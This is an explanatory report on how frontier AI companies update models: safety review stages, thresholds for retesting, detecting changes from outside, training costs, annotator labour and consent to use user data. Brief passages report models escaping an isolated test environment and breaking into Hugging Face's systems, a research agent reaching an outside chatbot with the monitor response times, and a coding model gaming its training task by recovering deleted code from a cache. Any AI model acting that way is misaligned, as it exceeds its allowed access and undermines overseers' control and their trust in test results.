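OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a longer process for the company's most capable models, which move from research to use by employees and then to public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

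The middle stage is a new kind of check. Before employees get a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, adds that some of these tests replay employees' earlier Codex sessions to see how the new model tends to act. Employees then use the model for real work, with access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before the public release, staff review the alerts from this period for signs that the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

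An earlier case shows why it is useful to include real work in tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. A limited number of employees tried it and ran into failures that the existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. One cause was that its models retained instructions less well over long sessions, which a short test would be unlikely to reveal. Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to retain instructions for longer and built a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of single actions. It tested the monitor on a small set of cases replayed from internal use.

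Employees of an AI company are unusual users, though. They are likely to notice a coding agent that ignores its limits, but less likely to find out how a chatbot responds to someone asking for encouragement to stop taking medication. This stage would therefore not necessarily have caught the GPT-4o problem.

OpenAI tightened controls on the research stage because testing had caused harm. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to give that order or trigger an automatic pause. On September 20, monitors detected a research agent that had found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot.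 According to 日本時事新聞, detection took less than 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the agent's work continued for another two and a half hours.

Some evidence suggests that these reviews delay releases. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not yet met its own safety standards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. Kolter said the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. Neither case shows that a minor update that gave a model an unpleasant personality would get the same attention.

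OpenAI has also started to move safety arguments earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI says it is working towards this.

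Outside evaluators may also be able to examine models more closely. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for publication and for settling disputes. How much independence it adds will depend on what the evaluators can publish when OpenAI disagrees with them.

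### When an update needs new safety tests

A company that releases updates every week cannot repeat months of expert testing for each one. It therefore has to specify in its safety framework, its written policy for handling severe risks, which changes require new tests.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to every frontier model the company plans to release and to significant changes in how an existing model is deployed. It covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A model fine-tuned from one that never reached the framework's "High" capability level ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. EconoTimes reports that both of OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 models are rated High for biology and chemistry and "Critical", the level above, for cybersecurity, so this exemption no longer covers updates to them.

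OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI updates a model's risk report if it has reason to believe its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold, for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. Every six months, it also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It may skip the update if capabilities have not materially changed since the last one, if the model is about as safe as before or safer, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

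Anthropic and Google have used similar rules, some of which include numbers. These rules come from dated versions of documents that companies revise often.

| Framework | What called for a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) | Four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
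| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) | An aim to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | For later versions of a released model, meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | For incremental updates, an unexpectedly significant increase in capability |

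The numerical rules are crude, but an outsider could tell whether a company had missed a deadline. Terms like "material" and "significant" let the company decide whether an update requires testing. They are also somewhat circular, because the company has to test an update to learn whether its capabilities have increased enough to require testing. Running cheap automated tests on every update can solve this problem, so OpenAI's lighter tests are more important than their name implies.

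Anthropic's rule measured change since the last fully assessed model, and OpenAI's six-month review measures it since the last report. Both baselines are fixed, so small gains are added together. The *Preparedness Framework* gives no baseline for an "unexpected" increase. If staff compared each update only with the previous one, a large increase could build up without any single step being unexpected. At Cursor's fastest pace, a model could go through nearly 900 checkpoints in six months.

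All these rules mainly concern increases in capability. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, which makes a model more dangerous without making it more capable. OpenAI's lighter tests can cover this, because a material change in a model's "risk profile" may also trigger them. Flattery would probably not trigger any tests, since the *Frontier Governance Framework* is about severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The ordinary release checks have to catch flattery and other problems that these rules don't cover.

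Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds the framework describes (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

### How outsiders detect a change

Outsiders cannot inspect the weights of a closed model, so they rely on the company's announcements and the model's output. Release notes are the easiest source to use but often the least complete. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to describe their known limitations. A company still cannot announce a change it has not noticed, such as the error that for 25 days made ChatGPT reason for less time than some users had chosen.

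Developers who use a model through a company's programming interface can often request a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of the newest one. Doing this, called *pinning*, protects their software from most updates and gives them a control for detecting changes. Suppose a developer sends the same prompts every day to a pinned version and to the newest one. If only the newest version's answers change, an update is the likely cause. If both change on the same day, the cause is more likely to be the company's servers or the developer's own code. People who use a chatbot's app usually can't pin a version.

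Tests that compare versions of a model also need to use the same settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on this benchmark of puzzle games until its developers turned on two settings, which tripled its score. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other, compaction, condensed long sessions to save space. With both on, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the model's weights were the same in both cases. Someone who tested an old version with one configuration and a new version with the other could have mistaken this difference for the effect of a huge update.

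### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known attempt to detect changes from outside, had a different problem. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same prompts. In the first draft, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many users had been complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse, and these results seemed to confirm this.

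Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study confused *capability*, what a model can do, with *behaviour*, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The drop in GPT-4's score therefore did not show that it had lost any mathematical ability. The June version's programs often failed to run because the model had added formatting marks around the code, and the study counted these as failures without checking whether the code itself was correct.

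The objection was largely right about capability. In a revised version of the study, with equal numbers of primes and composites, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about the level expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues found that the June version less often followed the instruction to reason step by step, and they attributed part of the fall to this. This is also a change in behaviour, and a different prompt might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

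An update can break software that depends on a model's old behaviour even if the model has not become less able. If a program runs GPT-4's code directly, new formatting marks break the program even when the code itself has improved. A study that counts such failures may correctly find that users have a problem but wrongly conclude that the model has become less able. To check whether the model has lost ability, a tester has to vary the prompts and see whether the old performance returns.

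### Comparing outputs statistically

A model's response is a random draw, so two different answers to the same prompt do not prove that the model has changed. The tester has to compare how often each answer occurs. If a model answers "yes" to a question in 62 of 100 attempts in May and 48 of 100 in June, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large slightly less than 5% of the time.

The more comparisons a tester makes, the more likely at least one will show a significant difference by chance. If the tester compares answers to 50 questions at the 5% significance level and the model has not changed, two or three questions would still be expected to show a difference. A single test repeated weekly for a year would have a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A careful auditor therefore sets a stricter threshold or combines all the prompts in one test.

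In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) took the second approach. They collected several responses to each prompt from a reference model and from the service under test. They then asked whether responses from the same source resembled one another more than responses from different sources did. If $k(y,z)$ measures how similar two texts are, the gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y,z)$$

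where $y$ and $y'$ come from the reference and $z$ and $z'$ from the service. The gap is zero on average if both produce the same distribution of texts. With about ten responses per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, so it still missed it in almost a quarter of attempts. Gao and colleagues then tested companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 services, 11 gave responses that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published.

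Meta's published weights gave that study a trustworthy reference. For a closed model, the only reference is the responses someone saved before the update, so an auditor who starts afterward has nothing to compare the new responses with.

Some services also reveal the probability of each token, which contains much more information than a finished text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Chauvin and colleagues (2025), found that repeatedly requesting a single token could reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Companies can block this method by no longer providing the probabilities. The method is also so sensitive that it flags changes no user would notice, and neither method shows whether the new responses are better or worse.

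### When a version disappears

Pinning protects users only while the company keeps the old version running. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users within days because so many users complained. The same conflict returned in November 2026. *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (Blake, 2026) reported that users called the replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Such complaints come from people who care enough to write, so they don't show how many users preferred the old model.

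A replacement model can be better overall and still fail at tasks the old version handled. Suppose a business has 1,000 recurring tasks, of which the old version handles 900 correctly and the new one handles 930. The new version might fix 75 of the 100 old failures but fail at 45 tasks that previously worked. Accuracy rises by three percentage points, but the business has 45 new faults to find, possibly in processes that nobody has checked for months. It must also rerun its tests and rewrite some of its prompts by the model developer's deadline, even if it would have preferred to keep the old version.

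After an update, people who use a chatbot for company or advice may lose a familiar manner that no benchmark measures. A company can reduce the disruption by giving long notice and keeping the old version available alongside the new one for a while.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so it could bring one back or study it later. This is a smaller commitment than keeping the models available. A researcher whose published experiment used a retired model cannot repeat it unless the company makes that model available again.

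## Compute, labour and permission to use data

Chips are the largest expense in most updates, and keeping an old version running uses chips that the company could use to train or serve its successor. Paying people to judge responses costs less in total, but far more per example than automatic scoring. Users' conversations cost almost nothing to collect, but the company needs permission to train on them.

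In an update that uses reinforcement learning, chips generate responses, score them, change the weights, test the candidate and serve the new version. Generating responses often takes longer than changing the weights, the step people usually think of as training.

### Why generation takes so long

The chips must read the model's weights from memory for every token it writes. A model with 32 billion weights stored at two bytes each takes up 64 gigabytes, so writing 10,000 tokens means reading 640 terabytes. Servers can use each read for many responses at once, but they still have to generate each response one token at a time. Once a response is finished, training can process all its tokens together.

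*SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on speed. When responses can reach 16,000 tokens, generation can use 70% of the computing resources, and one round of responses from a leading 32-billion-weight reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

During reinforcement learning, a few long responses can hold up all the others. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that in the main stage of reinforcement learning for two Cantonese models, generating responses took 81% of the time in a typical step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger. The larger model's responses averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some reached the limit of 16,384 and accounted for most of the waiting. In an earlier stage that used much less compute, generation took only 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks used 1,697 chip-hours,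 compared with 327 for further pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training combined. Failed attempts used another 775 chip-hours.

Developers often use most of their chips for generating attempts at tasks, though *SCALECUA* (2026), which trains models to operate a computer, is an exception. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that keeps 672 attempts at long tasks running at once. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its data, code and checkpoints.

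| Training run | Nodes generating | Nodes changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| FlashNext-RL | 3 | 1 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | 20 | 8 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | 7 | 2 |
| SCALECUA | 2 | 6 |

Even with this split, Olmo's training nodes were active for only 125 of the 1,000 seconds that each step took in a representative run. The team kept its generating chips busy by starting a new response whenever one finished, since waiting for the whole batch would have wasted up to 54% of the generating capacity. The team also sent new weights to the generating nodes without pausing them, which made generation up to four times as fast. The improved software cut a run for the smaller model from about 15 days to six.

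### Competition for the same chips

Generating responses for training is the same work as answering customers, so a company can use the same chips for either. Chips moved to reinforcement learning cannot serve users, so heavy customer use leaves fewer chips for training.

Cursor has a similar problem with the computers on which its models run code. AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, explains that training uses the infrastructure Cursor built for agents that customers run in the cloud. Customers' use is fairly steady, but training demand comes in large bursts that require Cursor to manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines.

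Training on live use avoids much of this competition. Cursor has to pay for Composer's responses to real requests anyway, and the users' reactions are free.

Scoring takes little compute if a program does it. In the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, checking answers took about 11 seconds over 150 steps. If the grader is another model, it needs its own chips. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) compared runs with equal compute budgets and found that a learned grader used a noticeable share of the budget, which rule-based scoring left for generating responses and learning from them. Training a larger model also allows fewer responses and fewer updates within the same budget. *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes moving scoring to a separate cluster so that it would not compete with the other jobs.

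Testing reasoning models takes a lot of compute because their answers are long. After supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo team spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. An A/B test requires little extra text generation, since the company would have answered those users anyway, but it needs chips loaded with each version. Installing the final weights takes little compute by comparison.

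### An itemised example

Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of Olmo 3 Think, which has 32 billion weights, at $2.75 million. They assume that 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips were reserved for 56 days at $2 per chip-hour. About 47 days went to the base model and nine to post-training. The costs below are estimates that apply the same price per chip-hour to the chips each stage used.

| Stage | Time | Chips | Estimated cost |
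|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 44.5 days | 512, later 1,024 | $1.95 million |
| Two later base-model stages | 2.5 days | 1,024 | $123,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, four learning rates | 36 hours | 1,024 | $74,000 |
| First reinforcement learning runs | 5 days | 224 | $54,000 |
| Continued run, for Olmo 3.1 | 21 days | 224 | $226,000 |

The table leaves out preference training, which took about 18 hours per set of trials but several days in practice because the cluster was unstable. It also omits evaluation, idle chips, salaries and earlier experiments on smaller models. The $2.75 million total excludes the continued run, which came later.

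A company that updated Olmo from the same base model would repeat only the post-training. Reserving the whole cluster for nine days would cost about $440,000, or 16% of the original total. But post-training takes a lot of trial and error. The team ran each stage several times because theory is little help in choosing the best settings, and it lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to technical problems.

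### Post-training's share of the total

Post-training used to account for a small part of total training compute. In 2025, The Decoder reported estimates by the research group Epoch AI that reasoning training used between $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ calculations, while the largest training runs used more than $10^{26}$. The ratio is 1% or less, though the figures come from different models.

The share has grown because developers reuse base models. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o. Cursor went further with Composer 2.5, which builds on Moonshot's work on Kimi K2 and K2.5. besthub.dev's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart from Cursor that attributes 85% of the model's total compute to Cursor's own training and the other 15% to Moonshot's work.

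handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, describes the whole 85% as post-training and reinforcement learning. That is probably too broad. Cursor began Composer 2 with a long stage of further pretraining on code, and Composer 2.5 had such a stage too, so some of the 85% belongs there.

Small experiments suggest that the best share of a fixed budget for reinforcement learning increases with model size. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated that it rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. Commercial models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, so these figures indicate a trend but don't establish the best share for them.

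Reinforcement learning's share of training calculations also understates its share of the cost. It requires the model to generate text, and chips doing this spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so they do fewer calculations per hour. If pretraining ran at 25% of a chip's top speed and reinforcement learning at 10%, the same number of calculations would cost two and a half times as much in reinforcement learning.

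The training runs that produce released models account for only a fraction of what companies spend on research computing. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that fraction for three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, counting both pretraining and post-training as part of the final runs.

| Company | Research computing | Estimated share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
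| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion (estimate) | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock exchange, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the runs from the models' size and training data. Their ranges are wide. For example, one video model, which makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total in the central estimate, could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. The money not spent on these runs went to experiments, generated data and unreleased models, so a company that budgets only for the version it releases will have far too little.

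### Annotators, specialists and environment builders

General annotators rate everyday conversations, often for tone or for how well a response follows instructions. Specialists such as lawyers, doctors and programmers judge work in their own field. Companies also pay specialists to write rubrics and engineers to build training environments.

A feature from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a rubric writer it calls Katya, who had lost her content marketing work to AI. She joined several hundred people on a project for Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data. They wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

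An environment builder might copy a travel website, write tasks such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, and write a program that checks the answers. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. A developer that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much.

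A cheap task can cost a developer more overall. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, and a faulty grader can waste all of it. Their interviewees considered resistance to reward hacking the most important sign of quality. They also wanted tasks that the model sometimes solves, even if only once in 64 or 128 attempts.

Developers can also make tasks automatically. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method in which a model deletes a feature from working code, the model in training rebuilds it, and the existing tests check the result. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. The model sometimes found shortcuts, and in one task it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file.

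### Prices and suppliers

Advertised pay varies widely. Lu's *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (2025) puts entry-level annotation at $15 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) reports a median of $50 across 3,262 advertised rates on December 5, 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, gives rates of up to $120 for software engineers, $170 for physicists and up to $400 for a civil rights lawyer.

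Platforms also advertise different rates for similar work. In law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work people get.

The main suppliers include Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing and Handshake AI. Surge had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024 from customers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to All Global News' *Silicon Valley bets big on ‘environments’ to train AI agents*. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and reported by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue came from foundation model developers. By November, a new funding round valued Mercor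 at $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026).

Estimates of the whole market are less reliable. Lu, who writes for a recruitment company, cites a market-research estimate of $3.77 billion for data collection and labelling in 2024, and a Time report that each major AI developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on data made by people. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in one year. Computing costs far more; Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

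### Working conditions

High advertised rates don't guarantee a steady income. Mercor told Katya she would have to pass a background check and install monitoring software. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and nobody told her what the data was for. Katya, who had been saving for a deposit on a flat, liked the work and the pay. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. When Mercor next offered her work, it asked her to attend an introduction on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing the contract.

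Her experience fits other accounts, though none measures how common it is. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a specialist workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, lists low wages, unpaid training, time spent waiting for work and a lack of mental health protection. The union has an interest in these workers' complaints, but journalists have found several of the same problems.

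Conditions for general annotators have been worse. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported what an outsourcing firm paid the people who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, an AFP report published by Dawn in October 2025, still found poor pay and exhausting work.

These conditions can also affect the data. Workers who don't know a project's purpose have to guess what the instructions leave out, and those paid per task have a reason to hurry. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts was easier than managing them, and one worried about contractors having a chatbot do the work, in which case the developer would pay expert rates for AI feedback.

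### The price of 100,000 judgments

Suppose a company wants 100,000 comparisons between two responses, and an expert needs ten minutes for each. That is about 16,700 hours of work. 茄子 reports that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a customer pays roughly $1.50 for every dollar that reaches the expert. With hourly pay $w$, the cost is

$$100{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{6}\,\text{hour} \times w \times 1.5$$

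Suppose each judgment by the AI judge uses the maximum that Olmo's judge could handle, 32,768 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens. This overstates typical use, because most comparisons are shorter. Cursor launched Composer 2.5 at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, with a faster option at six times the price.

| Judge | Unit price | Cost of 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
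| Contractor at the median rate | $50 an hour | $1.25 million |
| Software engineer | $120 an hour | $3 million |
| Lawyer | $400 an hour | $10 million |
| AI, standard price | about 2 cents each | $2,150 |
| AI, fast option | about 13 cents each | $12,900 |

The engineers cost about 1,400 times as much as the AI judge at its standard price. This assumes the engineers need ten minutes, but even at one minute they would cost about 140 times as much.

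The AI judgments still need checking. If engineers repeated 2% of them, the check would cost $60,000, nearly 30 times as much as the judgments themselves. The remaining human work would then mostly be finding out when the AI judge is wrong. That is worth the expense because experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that AI judges are weakest on the errors where a person's correction helps most.

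Price also explains the demand for rubrics. A lawyer who compares two responses produces one judgment. If the lawyer spends the same time writing a rubric, an AI grader can apply it to every later response to that prompt, though any mistakes in the rubric will affect all those grades.

### Anthropic's change of terms

A company may hold millions of conversations but lack permission to train on them. This limits its training data much as chips limit its computing, except that the company can't simply buy more permission.

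Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train new models on ordinary consumer chats, which set it apart from its competitors, according to heise's *Opt-out required* (2025). It then asked its consumer users for permission. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) set out these rules:

- The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code when people used it through those plans.
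- It did not cover services for businesses, governments and education, or developers' access through the programming interface.
- Anthropic would keep new and resumed conversations for five years if the user allowed training, and for 30 days otherwise. Feedback that users submitted about a response would also stay for five years.
- Users could change the setting at any time, and Anthropic would not use a deleted conversation for future training.

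Existing users had until October 8 to choose, later than the September 28 deadline heise first reported. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic justified the five-year retention period by the time it takes to develop a model. Models released in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, so data deleted after 30 days would be gone long before most of the training took place. That timeline better explains keeping data for about two years than for five, though Anthropic also wanted consistent data across several generations of models.

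Under their 2025 terms, OpenAI, Google and Meta all trained models on consumer conversations. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations unless the user turned this off, and by default excluded conversations from its business products. Google used Gemini conversations while the user's activity setting was on, and could keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years. Meta used conversations with Meta AI, and offered users in the European Union a form to object. All three companies revise these terms often.

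### What a default setting can show

The default setting for training on user conversations matters because many people never change it. For example, if 10% of users change the setting, whatever the default, the company can use conversations from 90% of users when training is on by default and from 10% when it is off. The users' opinions may be the same in both cases, so a high participation rate under an opt-out system is weak evidence of consent.

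Anthropic's requirement that users choose is better than not asking, since every user at least saw the question. But heise described it as a choice in which users had to object, and someone who wants to get back to work may accept whatever is on the screen. A user who agrees to training can also share information about people who were never asked, such as a colleague whose email the user pasted in.

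### Removing data after training

Deleting a conversation stops a company from using it again but does not remove its effect on a trained model. If training starts from weights $\theta_0$ and takes $T$ steps, the final weights are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t(\theta_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_t$ is the direction calculated from the examples in step $t$. Suppose step 5 included the deleted conversation. Without it, $g_5$ would have been different. Every later step would also have started from different weights and moved them in a different direction, so subtracting the conversation's part of step 5 does not give the weights that training would otherwise have produced.

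The certain way to remove a deleted conversation's influence from a model is to return to a checkpoint from before step 5 and train again without it. A company is unlikely to spend even as much as Olmo's post-training cost to remove one chat. Cheaper methods exist for making a model "unlearn" an example, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.

Like inherited habits, the effect of a deleted conversation lasts longer when a company trains its model continuously, as Cursor does, than when it restarts from an earlier model and can leave the conversation out of the next version. The conversation may also persist in a reward model or in rewritten examples based on it, so the company has to track those too.

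### Filtering and manipulation

Private details are so difficult to remove after training that companies try to take them out beforehand. Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Such filters find a phone number more easily than a story that identifies someone by their job, town and illness. If a million conversations contain private details, a filter that catches 99% of them still misses 10,000. A stricter filter would remove more private information, but also more of the detail that made the conversations useful.

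Companies also have to protect their feedback from people who want to distort it. Anyone who can rate responses can try to steer a model, and a coordinated group can make its view look more common than it is. A company can limit how much any one account contributes, look for suspicious patterns and compare users' ratings with those of trusted judges.

### The work that is missing

Excluding business customers' conversations from training protects their secrets but skews the data towards what people do on personal accounts. Suppose half of a model's conversations come from businesses, and contract reviews make up 20% of business conversations but 1% of consumer ones. Contract reviews then make up 10.5% of all conversations but 1% of those available for training.

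The company could count each consumer example about ten times, but a tenant's question about a lease is a poor substitute for a law firm's review of a merger. Instead, it can pay lawyers to write realistic cases or commission copies of office software. Barber and Denain found that such office tasks were a major growth area for builders of training environments. AI developers are paying contractors, in part, to recreate work that their business customers already do with their models.

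## Whether feedback data protects the leading companies

A company with many users can train on their reactions, while a newcomer has to buy judgments or find another way to learn what people want. This difference may protect the leading companies from competition. The argument that it does needs four premises:

1. More users give a company more useful feedback.
2. More useful feedback makes its model better.
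3. A better model attracts more users.
4. Rivals cannot get an adequate substitute for that feedback.

If all four are true, a small early lead grows by itself. Radsch (2026) defends a version of this argument in *Layered Data Layered Power*, using Google's search engine as the case study. Radsch argues that market power comes less from the data a company has stored than from its control over the data people will produce next. Meta's characters fit this account because the reward models behind them went out of date within months. A challenger therefore needs a steady supply of new conversations but doesn't have to match years of stored ones.

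Large companies collect feedback faster and see more of the unusual requests that a small company might never receive. The main objection to treating the extra feedback as an advantage is that much of it repeats what the company already knows, and some of it repeats the same bias. For example, collecting more heart reactions from users would not have taught Meta's chatbot to stop saying goodbye.

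### What ten times the feedback is worth

The second premise can be true and still give a leader little protection, because each extra piece of feedback usually helps less than the one before. Suppose a model's error rate $E$ falls with the amount of feedback $n$ as

$$E(n) = A\,n^{-b}$$

where $A$ sets the starting level and $b$ sets how quickly feedback helps. The exponents below are illustrative, not measurements of any product.

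| Amount of feedback | Error if $b = 0.1$ | Error if $b = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 20% | 20% |
| 10 times as much | 15.9% | 10.0% |
| 100 times as much | 12.6% | 5.0% |

Ten times the feedback cuts the error by about half when $b$ is 0.3, but by about 21% when $b$ is 0.1. At 0.1, halving the error takes 1,024 times the feedback.

The gap also narrows as both companies grow. If a leader always has ten times as much feedback as its challenger and $b$ is 0.3, a 10-point lead shrinks to 5 points after both have grown tenfold. Eventually users will stop noticing the difference.

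A company could estimate $b$ by training the same model on different amounts of its users' feedback, but the published accounts of deployed models don't include that experiment. Kleine Buening and colleagues got modest gains from selected conversations, which shows that feedback can help but not how much ten times as many conversations would add.

### Evidence from search engines

Search engines have learned from their users' clicks for decades, so researchers know more about the value of feedback for search engines than for language models. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2020 experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results using different shares of its click data, from 0.1% to 100%. People then rated some of the results without knowing which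 search engine had produced them.

For popular queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and the results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data. Each rare query came in only about once a week, but together they made up 74% of traffic. Google's results for rare queries were only slightly worse than for popular ones. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

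Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, reached a less worrying estimate for a larger company. Using Microsoft's internal records for Bing, they found that the share of results people clicked rose with the logarithm of the number of past queries. They estimate that giving Bing all of Google's data would raise that share from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their study more speculative than the rest because it relies on strong assumptions.

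The two studies are reasonably consistent, since Cliqz had so little data that more of it helped with most searches, while Bing already had enough that adding more helped only a little. A newcomer may therefore need a certain amount of feedback to compete, but the biggest company may not always pull further ahead by collecting more.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. A search engine mainly learns which pages people want for a particular query or a similar one. A language model can generalise more widely, so correcting one program it wrote may improve many others, and its developer doesn't need feedback on every request. But few people type the same long request to a chatbot, so almost all its traffic resembles the rare queries on which Cliqz struggled. Language models also get much of their ability from pretraining and automatically checked tasks, which don't need users.

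### Do better models win users?

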